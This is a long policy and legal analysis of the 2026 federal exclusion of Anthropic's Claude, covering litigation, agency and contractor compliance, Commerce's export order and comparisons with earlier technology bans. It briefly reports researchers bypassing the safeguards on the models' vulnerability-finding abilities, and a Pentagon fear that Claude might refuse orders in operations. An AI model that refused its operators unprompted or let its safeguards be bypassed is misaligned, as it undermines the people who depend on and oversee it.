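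A single product can be used in both defense work and other work. If a software company sells the same scheduling tool, built on Claude, to the Army and to Veterans Affairs, it must replace Claude in the Army's version, but Lin's judgment bars Veterans Affairs from relying on the President's post to demand the same change. The company then has to maintain two versions or move both customers to another model. Moving both would remove Claude from an agency that no valid ban covers. Trade groups told the California court that their members were already having to re-engineer products to keep their Pentagon contracts.

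The designation also affects Anthropic more than an ordinary change of supplier would. Everyone in both cases agreed that the Pentagon may buy AI from another company. Section 4713 also lets the Pentagon force other companies to leave Claude out of their defense work, and the designation includes a public finding of risk that customers elsewhere may notice.

### What could still change

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Rehearing by the full court, called "en banc", is rare and requires a majority vote of its active judges. The court had not ruled on the request by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive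 branch. Three cases are a small sample, and he did not treat them as a guarantee.

The full court's main question would be how to read the definition. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argued that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words about the act described different threats. Such legislative history does not bind judges, and some give it little weight. The majority's plain reading also has support in the text, because Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 although it already had a model that said "an adversary". The counterargument is that "any person" settles who can pose a risk but not what that person must do.

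If the full court takes the case, it will ordinarily set aside the panel's judgment while it reviews the case. The exclusion would still stay in force during that time, because the court refused to suspend it in April. If Anthropic won, the Pentagon could still decline to buy Claude, but it would need another legal ground to keep Claude out of its contractors' defense work.

The government's appeal against the March injunction has been on hold in the Ninth Circuit because both sides asked to wait for the D.C. Circuit. That wait ended in September unless they extended it. The appeal also matters less now, because a final judgment normally replaces a preliminary injunction. The government had 60 days to appeal the final judgment, which would stay in force during an appeal unless a court suspended it. If the Ninth Circuit reversed Lin, the President's ban could take effect again, without a new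 order, at every civilian agency that had obeyed it.

Congress could settle the dispute over the definition without waiting for the courts. A few words in an annual defense authorization act would be enough, and Congress used such acts to pass Section 3252's predecessor, the Kaspersky ban and Section 889. Adding "an adversary" to Section 4713 would undo most of the September ruling, and deleting the phrase from Section 3252 would reverse much of the Pentagon's August loss on the statute. Neither change would settle the free speech claim, because Congress cannot authorize officials to punish a company for what it says.

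## Which agencies and contractors went on using Claude, April to December 2026

Federal offices continued to use Anthropic's models throughout 2026, including some offices in the department that had excluded the company. Nobody publishes a full list of the government's AI use, so the evidence comes from contract records, officials' remarks and press reports, and probably misses some offices.

| When in 2026 | Who | What happened | Evidence |
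|---|---|---|---|
| By April 19 | National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon | Used Mythos | Press reports, which Judge Lin cited |
| May and July | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Ordered Claude through a reseller | Federal contract records |
| June | Several agencies | Wanted Mythos but had no instructions | Agency technology leaders |
| Late summer | Energy Department | Staff wanted Claude, which the department first bought in 2024 | The department's top technology official |
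| September 10 | Pentagon | Had about a tenth of its classified AI work still to move off Claude | The official in charge of the move |

### The Pentagon's moving deadline

Hegseth's post in February gave the Pentagon until August 27 to stop using Claude. A March memorandum from the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, allowed 180 days, which moved the deadline to September 2. Breaking Defense (2026) obtained a second memorandum from Davies, stamped April 2, that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to September 29. The two texts are almost identical, but the April one omits the description of Anthropic as "an unacceptable supply chain risk".

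The Pentagon did not answer the outlet's questions about the change. A week earlier, Judge Lin had blocked the Section 3252 designation, but the Section 4713 exclusion remained in force. The most likely reason for the change is that a new memorandum let the Pentagon continue the removal without repeating a finding that the court had just told it not to act on.

Davies told officials to start with the systems that matter most, including nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defense, according to The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). She kept sole power to grant waivers and would consider them only for mission-critical activities, CBS News reported. The Star quoted one person who expected "a flurry of waiver requests". No waiver has become public, so it is unclear whether the requests came or how Davies answered them.

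Maven, software from the data company Palantir that helps the military find and rank targets, was probably the hardest system to change. Claude was built into it, and the military was using it in the campaign in Iran when the ban began, according to Capital Brief. On March 20, before the deadline, Colonel Arlon Smith said the Marine Corps would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, 2026, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*).

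On September 10, two weeks after the deadline in Hegseth's post, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved to other models, that Maven had moved "months ago" and that the remainder would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On that schedule, the Pentagon had missed the August 27 and September 2 deadlines but would meet the September 29 deadline. Michael did not explain whether the 90% referred to systems, users or amount of work.

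Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on October 11 that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude, with no effect on operations. He listed the replacements as models from OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. He also said that customers' freedom to switch models has driven Palantir's commercial growth (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Sankar knows Maven well, but he has a commercial reason to say the switch went smoothly, and Michael had led the dispute with Anthropic. As with Kaspersky in 2018, the only public accounts of the removal come from the people responsible for it.

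Michael also gave a reason for the change that was unrelated to the quarrel, saying the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on one model, since any developer can fall behind. He said troops using Maven preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. The risk of relying on one model is a good reason to add suppliers, but not a reason to exclude one.

OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the ban on Anthropic. It first agreed to the flexibility the Pentagon wanted, then added limits on surveillance after protests, according to Scientific American. The Pentagon was therefore willing, at least in some form, to buy from a company that asked for one of the two restrictions it had refused to accept from Anthropic.

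Some officials kept using Claude privately. One told Vincent of getting as much done in 20 minutes at home with a personal subscription as in four hours on government systems. The official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own platform, which could not run agents or work inside an email inbox. Adding Claude to the platform would not have removed those limits.

### The NSA and Mythos

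By April 19, the press had reported that the NSA was using Mythos, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). The D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the Section 4713 exclusion eleven days earlier, and Davies had just ordered every part of the Pentagon to remove Anthropic's software.

The NSA could still have been acting lawfully. An exclusion stops purchases, so the agency could keep a product it already had until the removal deadline. Davies could have granted a waiver, or the agency could have tested the model without buying it. The NSA's legal basis is not public.

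The government can defend the apparent contradiction of buying a model for laboratory work that it would not trust in combat. Michael feared that Claude would refuse an order or behave unexpectedly during an operation. But analysts who use a model to look for weaknesses in software can check its findings and switch to another tool if it refuses.

But Hegseth's exclusion covered all of Anthropic's products. Michael's memorandum had described Claude as a black box in the hands of "a hostile party". That would be a reason to keep it away from the NSA above all, because the agency's networks hold some of the government's most sensitive secrets. Lin took the government's interest in Mythos as evidence that officials did not believe their own accusation. The use of Mythos is weaker evidence against the narrower theory the D.C. Circuit accepted, under which a supplier can pose a risk without bad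 intent.

### Civilian agencies

Lin's injunction of March 26 allowed the civilian agencies in the lawsuit to use Claude again, but it did not settle whether the White House wanted them to. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that by June 10 agency technology leaders were complaining that they had no clear direction on how to get Mythos and use it on their networks.

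An agency head in that position had a court order allowing the use of Claude and a post, never withdrawn, in which the president condemned it. Buying Claude might anger the White House, but refusing it might leave a network less protected. The earlier bans had not caused this problem, because a directive or statute stayed in force until someone formally changed it.

FedScoop found in contract records that the FCC signed delivery orders for Claude in May and July with Carahsoft, a company that resells software to the government. The President's ban had addressed "EVERY" agency, and the injunction did not name the FCC because it was not among the 18 bodies Anthropic had sued. The FCC's reasons are not on record. It is an independent regulator run by commissioners, which may have made it readier to treat the President's post as having no force. The orders show that the ban was no longer stopping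 purchases even at an agency without its own court order to rely on.

The Energy Department was divided over Claude. Its nuclear security agency paused work with Anthropic's models in March, but by early September the department's top technology official was telling FedScoop that "everybody wants" Claude and that the department had first bought it in 2024. His remark is better evidence of demand than of use, since he did not say how many offices had Claude.

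### The June export controls

In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to limit foreign access to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, one of its general models, according to *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026). This order restricted whom Anthropic could supply, whereas the earlier measures had restricted what agencies could use. By June 13 Anthropic had suspended both models.

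The order concerned foreigners, but Anthropic switched the models off for all customers, probably because it could not reliably separate the people it was allowed to serve from those it was not. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even if that person is in the United States. An AI company usually knows an account's email address, payment details and approximate location, but it does not normally know the citizenship of each employee at a business customer, and it may know even less when another company resells the model. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed foreign nationals in the United States, so a full suspension was the safest way to comply at short notice.

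Parts of the NSA also lost access to the suspended product, The New York Times reported on June 23. The NSA's parent department was trying to remove Anthropic's products, but this loss resulted from another department's order.

The loss of access at the NSA is relevant to the dispute over whether Anthropic could cut off the military. The company had told the courts that it cannot shut down a model the Pentagon has installed on its own systems. If the suspension reached the NSA directly, the offices that lost access were probably using Mythos through servers that Anthropic or a cloud provider controlled. Supporters of the government could cite this as proof that a supplier can switch off a model that intelligence staff depend on. Anthropic could answer that a government order caused the shutdown, and that if the offices that kept access had their own copies, this supports what it told the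 courts.

Commerce soon lifted the controls, and by July 3 Axios was reporting on how the models had come back. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reports that Anthropic had meanwhile given its co-founder Tom Brown a larger role in its dealings with the White House, and that personality differences under Dario Amodei's leadership had worsened the clash with the administration. It is not clear from the public accounts how much of the settlement was due to Brown and how much to changes in the models or their safeguards.

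Commerce's June order cut off access to the models in a day or so, which the purchasing bans had not done in months. Nobody had to search a network, amend a contract or ask a subcontractor what was in its software, because the models ran on computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. Agencies with an urgent need can ask for a waiver from a purchasing ban, but the June order offered customers no such option, so they had to wait until Commerce and Anthropic settled the matter.

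The Pentagon did not want to depend on Anthropic's models, while Commerce did not want foreigners to have them. Both concerns could be valid, as they could when Commerce licensed chip sales to Huawei and Congress kept Huawei's routers out of federal offices.

### Lutnick and Michael, September 2 and 3

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick appeared on stage with Brown on September 2 at a meeting of technology ministers in North Carolina. He said afterward that Anthropic and the government were "in tune together", FedScoop reported. He told Axios "We trust Anthropic", and when asked whether he trusted Amodei, he said the company had "done what we asked" and was "back on the right side".

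The next day Michael wrote on X that Anthropic "is still a designated Supply Chain Risk" at the Department of War and "for the Defense Industrial Base", the companies that supply the military. The same day, the government's lawyers told the D.C. Circuit that Lin's ruling should not persuade it.

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told FedScoop that the statements seem contradictory because they are. They plainly conflicted as policy, but legally Lutnick and Michael were describing different things. Lutnick's department had imposed and lifted the export controls, and he has no say over what the Pentagon buys. Michael was right that the Section 4713 exclusion remained in force, since Lin had no power over it.

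Michael's phrase about the industrial base was harder to defend. The exclusion applies to military suppliers only in their Pentagon work. A week before Michael's post, Lin had cancelled Hegseth's order that suppliers end all business with Anthropic. A supplier reading the post could easily conclude that this wider order was still in force. Simona Grossi, a law professor at Loyola Marymount University who filed a brief supporting Anthropic, told FedScoop that such mixed messages burden the company, because others may avoid it "for fear of becoming the administration's next target".

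On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon contracts. Four days later, President Trump signed his main AI agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). Under the accord, Anthropic and five other companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

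### What the exclusion requires of contractors

A company with a Pentagon contract may not use Anthropic's products on that contract. Davies's March memorandum gave contracting officers 30 days to notify their contractors, and contractors had to certify by the end of the 180 days that they had complied. TechNet and the three trade groups that joined its brief read the rule as covering anything a company uses in performing the contract. They take that wording from the FASCSA clause, which the FAR's drafters wrote mainly for orders that follow a council recommendation. It is debatable whether the clause by itself can support one agency's exclusion, but a contractor that has signed a certification has made a separate promise.

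Hegseth's order against all commercial activity with Anthropic would have gone much further.

| What a Pentagon contractor does | Under the exclusion, still in force | Under Hegseth's order, now cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Sells the Army a planning tool with Claude inside | Must take Claude out | Forbidden |
| Drafts reports for a Navy contract with Claude | Must stop | Forbidden |
| Answers private customers' emails with Claude | Allowed | Forbidden |
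| Sells Veterans Affairs a tool that uses Claude | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Rents offices or computers to Anthropic | Allowed | Forbidden |

The last row would have mattered most to Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell cloud computing to the Pentagon and offer Claude to their customers. Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic and supply much of its computing power. Read literally, the order would have made each of them choose between the military and Anthropic, which could not have served anyone without its computing suppliers. None of this happened, but Mortlock and colleagues warned clients in the first days that the Pentagon might threaten to designate other companies that kept working with Anthropic, even on business unrelated to the government.

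### Finding Claude in a contractor's work

The narrower rule is simple to state and hard to obey, because a company can use Claude without having any dealings with Anthropic.

Many businesses use Claude through a cloud provider. For example, an engineer at a firm that designs radar parts might open the firm's cloud account, pick Claude from a menu of models and send it a question. The firm's financial records show a payment to the cloud provider for computing, so someone has to examine the usage logs to find out who used Claude and on which contract. Finding this use is harder than stopping it, because the firm can usually switch Claude off for the whole account in minutes.

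A product with Claude built into it takes more work. Suppose the radar firm also pays for a program that summarizes meetings, and the program's maker sends the recordings to whichever model is cheapest that month. The firm has to ask the maker which model it uses, and the answer may be out of date within a quarter. If the maker will not promise to leave Claude out, the firm must stop using the program for its Pentagon work or keep those meetings off it. If the maker replaces Claude, it has to test the program again, since instructions that worked with Claude may produce worse answers with another model.

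Code is the most awkward case. A programmer might have used Claude in 2025 to write part of a logistics system that the Air Force now runs. The code carries no reliable mark of its origin and works without a connection to Anthropic. The company used Claude lawfully at the time, so it has nothing left to stop doing, and it can reasonably argue that the code is its own product. But if "use" includes relying on Claude's past work, the company would have to find and rewrite code that nobody can identify with confidence. The words "developed using" in the DeepSeek order raise the same question.

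Anthropic has also published open-source software. The best known is the Model Context Protocol, a common method for connecting AI models to other programs and data, which OpenAI and Google have adopted too. A contractor that replaced Claude with ChatGPT could therefore still be running code that began at Anthropic. A person quoted by The Star in March said contractors might struggle to rule out open-source code from Anthropic. Such code seems to pose little danger, since anyone can read it and Anthropic cannot change a copy the contractor already has.

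These uncertainties push companies to do more than the rule requires. A contractor that certifies wrongly may face legal claims, while one that drops Claude everywhere loses only a useful tool that it can replace. For a company with a large Pentagon business and little attachment to Claude, a complete ban makes more sense. This incentive remained after Lin's ruling removed Hegseth's order.

### What contractors did

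Fortune (2026) reported that some military contractors were cutting ties with Anthropic by March 6, two days after the formal designations. Capital Brief also described defense technology companies dropping Claude in those first days. Most public information about contractors dates from that first month, when Hegseth's wider order was still in force and companies had reason to take it literally. It is not known how many of them returned to Claude for their private work after the injunction.

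Palantir is the clearest case of a large contractor that changed models. It removed Claude from Maven for the Pentagon and, by Michael's account, did so well before the deadline. Its software lets application developers choose among several models, which made the change easier than it would have been for a product designed around one model. Sankar's remarks were about the Pentagon and do not show that Palantir dropped Claude for its other customers.

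Carahsoft, which sells software to both the military and civilian agencies, supplied the FCC with Claude in May and July. Hegseth's order would have forbidden those sales because it barred companies that do business with the military from commercial activity with Anthropic. But Lin's temporary injunction was blocking the order by then, and the exclusion did not cover the FCC's purchases, so Carahsoft could keep selling Claude to the agency while the Pentagon was paying others to remove it.

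## Why enforcement fragments, and what that predicts for AI developers

Agencies have enforced federal technology bans unevenly since 2017, even when Congress wrote a ban to cover the whole government. The table compares nine measures. Removal times start from the date of the order or of the instruction that put it into effect.

| Ban | Who ordered it | Whom it bound | First removals | Exceptions | Known breaches or gaps | In court |
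|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky directive, 2017 | Homeland Security | Civilian agencies | Within two months | National security systems; code inside other products | None reported, but no independent checks | Government won |
| Kaspersky statute (Section 1634) | Congress | All agencies, then contractors | Ten months allowed | None | On government networks in 2019; in GSA's catalog until 2023 | Government won |
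| Huawei, ZTE and three others (Section 889) | Congress | Agencies' purchases; contractors' own equipment | None required | Waivers for the Pentagon, USAID and Justice | Barred items on GSA contracts | Government won, but lost a later case about a waiver |
| Acronis, 2025 | Director of National Intelligence | Intelligence agencies and SCI systems | Not public | None public | None known | No known suit |
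| TikTok on government devices | Congress, through OMB | Executive agencies, then contractors | Due within 30 days | Law enforcement, national security, research | Possibly the White House's own account | No known ruling |
| DeepSeek, 2025 | Individual agencies | Their own staff and networks | Days | Varied | None known | No known suit |
| DeepSeek, 2026 | Homeland Security, on the council's recommendation | Civilian agencies | Not public | On request, with a justification | None known | No known suit |
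| Anthropic, President's post | The President | Every executive agency | Hours | Six months for agencies like the Pentagon | FCC orders in May and July, after an injunction that did not name it | Government lost |
| Anthropic, Section 4713 | Secretary of War | The Pentagon, and contractors' work for it | Weeks | Waivers, none public | NSA use of Mythos on an unknown legal basis | Government won 2–1; rehearing request pending |

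"None known" can mean that nobody has checked. GSA's inspector general audited contracts for Kaspersky and Section 889 products, but nobody has published a similar audit for Acronis, DeepSeek or Claude. How quickly agencies start enforcing a ban is also a poor guide to how thorough it will be. Agencies blocked Claude within hours of the President's post, but by May a federal regulator was ordering Claude.

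Five explanations could account for the unevenness, and none of them fits every case.

### The reach of the issuer's authority

Most differences between departments follow from the law, since most officials can bind only their own part of the government.

The number of separate powers has also grown. The Justice Department's *Supply-Chain Security* lists the FCC's Covered List, the Federal Acquisition Security Council and Section 889 as distinct programs. *Summary of “Banned in D.C.”*, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), adds the Commerce Department's rule on technology transactions.

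These boundaries explain how Carahsoft could lawfully sell Claude to the FCC during the Pentagon's removal campaign. They also fit the Acronis order and Homeland Security's order against DeepSeek. They do not explain why bans sometimes fail within the agencies they cover. Section 1634 covered every agency, yet Kaspersky code stayed on government networks. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, yet it used Mythos while the Pentagon was excluding Anthropic. The boundaries also do not explain why GSA, which the Acronis order did not cover, removed Acronis products from contracts that civilian agencies use.

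### What agencies know about their own systems

Agencies can remove only the banned technology they can find. The best evidence is Kaspersky's hidden code and the Pentagon's Chinese cameras. A search for the best-known company names would have missed many of those cameras.

Claude is harder to trace than a camera, especially in old code it helped write. TechNet and its partners told the D.C. Circuit that companies also use Claude to test their products, including for security certifications the government requires. The groups wanted the court to strike down the exclusion, so they had a reason to stress the burden.

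Poor records do not fully explain uneven enforcement. Civilian agencies found and blocked Claude within days because most staff reached it through a few shared platforms, and TikTok was just as easy to find on a phone. Poor records also explain only accidental failures, but the FCC ordered Claude by name.

### What replacement costs

Agencies moved quickly when they had a substitute, as most did for Kaspersky's antivirus. When they had none, officials granted exceptions or waited. USAID and the Justice Department got waivers for countries whose phone networks run on Chinese equipment, and rural American carriers kept Huawei equipment until Congress funded its replacement. CNAS, a Washington think tank, argues that banning all risky Chinese technology would be expensive and impractical, but that many of the proposed ways to reduce the risk are inadequate (CNAS 2025).

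Two Pentagon cases suggest that enforcement does not fragment mainly because replacing a vendor is expensive or difficult. The department left its Chinese cameras in place for years because officials could not agree on what to do, although replacing them would have cost the military little. Maven, the targeting software, was probably the hardest system to remove Claude from, yet according to Emil Michael it moved off Claude months before some other classified work did. The Pentagon's chief information officer had told offices to start with the most important systems, so a clear priority can outweigh difficulty.

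### Doubts about the reason given

Officials may enforce a ban weakly because they do not believe the accusation or because they think it is political. They rarely put this in writing, so the evidence is indirect. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said he trusted Anthropic while the Pentagon was still excluding it. The White House opened a TikTok account while its own instruction barred the app from government phones. On his first day back in office, President Trump had sought to delay enforcement of the 2024 law against TikTok, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

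The government's critics gave agencies reasons for doubt in the Anthropic case too. An analysis in Lawfare accepted that Claude raises real concerns about vendor reliability, but found that the designation went beyond the statute and that Hegseth's public statements might have ruined the government's case in advance.

The first month of that case is strong evidence against this explanation. Thirteen civilian agencies acted against Claude although nobody had written a finding of risk for civilian systems. GSA likewise dropped Acronis although the intelligence agencies had published no reason for their order. The agencies complied regardless of how strong the public case was. They may act on doubts mostly when it is safe to do so, since all the known purchases and uses that went against the Anthropic ban became known after the March injunction.

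### Court rulings

Much of the present division between the Pentagon and other agencies comes from two court rulings. Judge Lin's injunction broke up the President's ban, and the D.C. Circuit's September decision left the Pentagon's exclusion in place. Simona Grossi, the law professor who supported Anthropic in the California case, asked in FedScoop whether the Pentagon can carry out the Section 4713 determination without violating the injunction against the directive that led to it. The September decision makes a violation harder to argue, because it upheld the determination.

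Court rulings cannot explain the uneven enforcement in the older cases, which persisted for years after the government defeated both Kaspersky and Huawei in court. The March injunction did not settle matters by itself either, since agency technology leaders were still waiting in June for the White House to tell them whether they could use Mythos. The Court of Federal Claims even made enforcement more consistent when it held that GSA had misread Section 889 in refusing to honor USAID's waiver.

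Legal authority therefore best explains the differences between departments, while poor records and replacement costs best explain the failures within them. Doubt and litigation changed the outcome mainly in the Anthropic case, the only one in which the vendor was American and claimed that the government had punished its speech.

### Whether a president's word is enough

The events of March 2026 also support an opposite reading, in which legal boundaries matter little once a president speaks. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026) noted that there were no governmentwide instructions to carry out the President's post. Agencies obeyed the post anyway. The law firm Goodwin (2026) reported in March that observers expected more agencies to follow. On this reading, the earlier bans took so long because no president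 had pressed agencies to hurry.

Lin's ruling does not refute this, because she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his authority. A future order for agencies to drop a company might survive in court if the president avoided insults, gave a security reason and let the company reply first.

Agencies obeyed in the easiest way, by closing accounts and blocking websites. The Pentagon, which had built Claude into its systems, needed more than six months to comply, even with a written order backed by a statute.

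Nobody can tell how long civilian agencies would have kept the ban in place, because a court stopped it after 27 days. Their hesitation over Mythos in June suggests that the post still influenced them after the court blocked the ban. A president can start a ban in a day, but it is unknown whether an order with no statute or contract clause behind it would hold for a year.

### Whether one body should decide

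Many officials and researchers see uneven enforcement as a failure. A fact sheet from the America First Policy Institute lists the many offices that screen foreign technology and describes them as often "ill-equipped and under-authorized". The law firm McCarter & English (2024) describes the council as Congress's remedy for an "a la carte approach" to banning products. The Georgetown report recommends one master list of barred technology and better coordination among federal, state and local governments.

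Congress has kept ordering a la carte since it created the council in 2018. Besides the TikTok act, it has passed separate purchasing bans on certain Chinese computer chips and drones. Representative James Comer listed these bans to the House in November 2024, according to the Congressional Record, and argued for a standard procedure that Congress could start itself. The bill he sponsored with Representative Jamie Raskin would have worked like this:

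- Congress names a company in a statute as a "covered source of concern".
- Within 270 days, the council sends binding orders against the company to the three officials who already issue FASCSA orders (the heads of Homeland Security, the Pentagon and national intelligence), or tells Congress why it will not.
- Those three officials have 90 days to issue the orders, which must take effect within another year.
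- An official can waive an order for up to a year and renew the waiver for 180 days, but must notify Congress each time. Intelligence activities get a broader exemption.
- The council checks whether the three officials have issued the orders, and only the council can cancel them.

The procedure would make bans more uniform but slower. If everyone used all the time allowed, a ban would take effect 725 days, or almost two years, after Congress named the company. By comparison, NASA barred DeepSeek 11 days after the release of its R1 model.

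The House passed the bill, but it did not become law. Representative William Timmons introduced a new version in January 2026, the *Federal Acquisition Security Council Improvement Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The older bill would have put the National Cyber Director in charge of the council, while the new one would let the President choose any member as chair.

The best argument for centralizing is that agencies share data and connect their networks, so an intruder who enters through the least careful agency may reach the others. Civilian agencies kept buying Kaspersky for years after better-informed agencies had removed it. A central procedure can also be fairer to the vendor, because the vendor gets one notice, one chance to reply and one court. DeepSeek got none of these from the agencies that banned it by email.

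Some people defend the legal limits that cause uneven enforcement, though few praise the unevenness for its own sake. TechNet and its partners argued that if one agency can turn a contract dispute into a governmentwide finding of risk, "the procurement framework Congress built protects no one". Mayer Brown's *Pentagon Designates Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) stresses that even FASCSA orders are supposed to cover only contractors' federal work, not their commercial business.

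The strongest argument for fragmented enforcement is that it limits the harm from error and abuse. If one secretary misjudges a vendor, or wants to punish it, the vendor loses one customer, whereas a binding list would extend a mistaken finding to every agency at once. Other departments can examine the same product and reach their own view. Their disagreement is also evidence against the accusation, as it was when Lin cited the government's interest in Mythos as a reason to doubt the government's accusations.

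The Anthropic case is a problem for supporters of both a central list and divided authority. A central list would need safeguards to stop a president from adding a company simply because he wanted it there. Divided authority protected Anthropic poorly at first. The civilian agencies were free to make their own judgments, but 13 of them acted without making one, and the company's protection came from a court.

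The two sides also tend to have different vendors in mind. Both versions of the bill define a source of concern as a company that a foreign adversary controls, or that endangers national security through its ties to that country's military or intelligence services. Refusing contract terms would not by itself make an American developer a source of concern. But the 2024 text did not change Section 4713's definition of risk, so a department acting alone could still have excluded such a developer.

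Nextgov/FCW's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026) describes an attempt to close that gap. Representative Sam Liccardo proposed barring agencies from blacklisting companies that refuse to deploy high-risk technology in situations that could harm Americans. The House Financial Services Committee rejected his amendment, 16 to 25. One list for vendors under foreign control, combined with a narrower rule for domestic ones, would meet most of the objections on both sides, though someone would still have to decide which companies belong in which group.

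### Stopping purchases or stopping the supplier

A purchasing ban depends on action by many buyers, while an order to the supplier needs only one company to act. On the day the Commerce Department's June letter arrived, Anthropic announced that it was disabling both models (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026).

The speed came more from the product than from the legal power. Many Kaspersky customers kept their software running after Commerce banned its sale in 2024, because it ran on their own machines. But a model that runs on the developer's servers stops working when the developer closes access. A copy on the Pentagon's network would keep working, and so would open weights someone had already downloaded.

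Orders of this kind against AI models also rest on untested law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter cited Commerce's power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and its power over exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised that using software remotely through the cloud is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that Commerce may not have had that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

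The government had a substantial reason to act. Researchers had reportedly found a way to bypass the safeguards on the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Mayer Brown had doubts about the law but accepted that the concern about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis. A federal purchasing ban would not have reduced that danger, because the users of concern were foreign.

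Anthropic replied that the method it had seen exposed only a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. The company said it supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set by statute. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the order's breadth unprecedented and warned that private, one-off directives leave industry and the public uninformed about the threat.

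Even this order fragmented once officials began making exceptions. In a June 26 letter, Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again but made no exception for Fable 5. The list included major American companies and government agencies, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). By July 1 Commerce was giving permission to restore both models, according to *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026). One official chose who would get these exceptions, whereas under a purchasing ban the buyers ask for them, often in private.

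### Predictions for a future ban

These cases support six predictions about the next attempt to restrict a frontier AI developer:

- Staff will lose access to chat tools within days, but products with the model built in will keep it for months. An independent inventory showing that both kinds of use ended equally fast would refute this.
- If only one department acts and the President stays out of it, at least one agency elsewhere will still be buying from the developer six months later. Complete federal purchasing records that showed no such sale would refute this.
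- Contractors will drop the model more widely than the rule requires. A survey finding that most affected contractors had kept it for their private customers would refute this.
- The department that issues the ban will grant waivers, or tolerate use, where the model is much better than its rivals, most likely in cybersecurity. An outside audit that found neither would refute this, but the department's own statement would not be enough.
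- Courts will more readily uphold a department's refusal to buy than a ban that reaches other departments or private business. An appeals court that upheld a governmentwide ban based on a company's contract terms would refute this. So would rulings that struck down the narrow and wide bans alike.
- An order to the supplier will cut off hosted models within days and leave installed copies running. It would refute this if hosted customers kept access for weeks, or if the developer could shut down copies on the government's own systems.

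The predictions about hosted models and chat tools are the safest, because they depend on how the software runs. The prediction about waivers is the hardest to check, because the Pentagon hasn't published any waivers. The prediction about courts is based on two conflicting decisions, and both could change on appeal.

### One department designates a developer

Suppose the Secretary of War cites an urgent threat and excludes Larkfield, an invented American developer, under Section 4713. The President says nothing, and the council issues no order. The Pentagon runs Larkfield's model on its own classified network. The CIA uses it through a cloud provider, and civilian agencies buy it through a shared GSA contract.

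| Who | Day 1 | Day 30 | Day 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon offices | Close chat accounts; keep installed systems running during a phase-out | Report where they use the model | Have replaced it in most systems and seek waivers for the rest |
| NSA, part of the Pentagon | Must follow the exclusion | Asks for a waiver or plans a replacement | Has stopped, or continues under a waiver that the public cannot see |
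| CIA | May go on using the model | Reviews the Pentagon's evidence and decides for itself | Probably still uses it, unless the Director of National Intelligence has acted |
| Civilian agencies | May go on buying | Wait to see what GSA does | Mostly still buy it if GSA has kept it |
| Pentagon contractors | Ask their lawyers what the exclusion covers | Ask their suppliers which models they use | Certify that their Pentagon work is free of the model; many have dropped it altogether |

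Larkfield has 30 days to answer the Pentagon's notice. If the Pentagon sent the notice with the order, it may not start reading the reply until a month after the exclusion took effect.

GSA's decision matters most for civilian agencies. GSA can apply FASCSA orders to its shared contracts, as it did with Acronis, but a Section 4713 exclusion is not one of those orders, so GSA would need another reason to drop Larkfield. If it did drop Larkfield, civilian agencies would lose their easiest way to buy the model, even though no ban covered them.

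By day 180 the Pentagon has nearly finished removing Larkfield's model, but the courts probably haven't ruled. The D.C. Circuit took 206 days from Hegseth's determination to decide Anthropic's case, even after agreeing to hear it quickly. Larkfield could win a few weeks later and compete for Pentagon work again, but nobody would have to reinstall its model or reverse the changes contractors had made.

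If the President had also told every agency to stop using Larkfield, civilian agencies would probably have cut it off on the first day, and the company could have asked a trial court to block that order within about a month. If Commerce had instead ordered Larkfield to suspend access, the CIA and the civilian agencies could have lost the hosted model that evening. The Pentagon's installed copy, the one that worried the Secretary, would have kept running.

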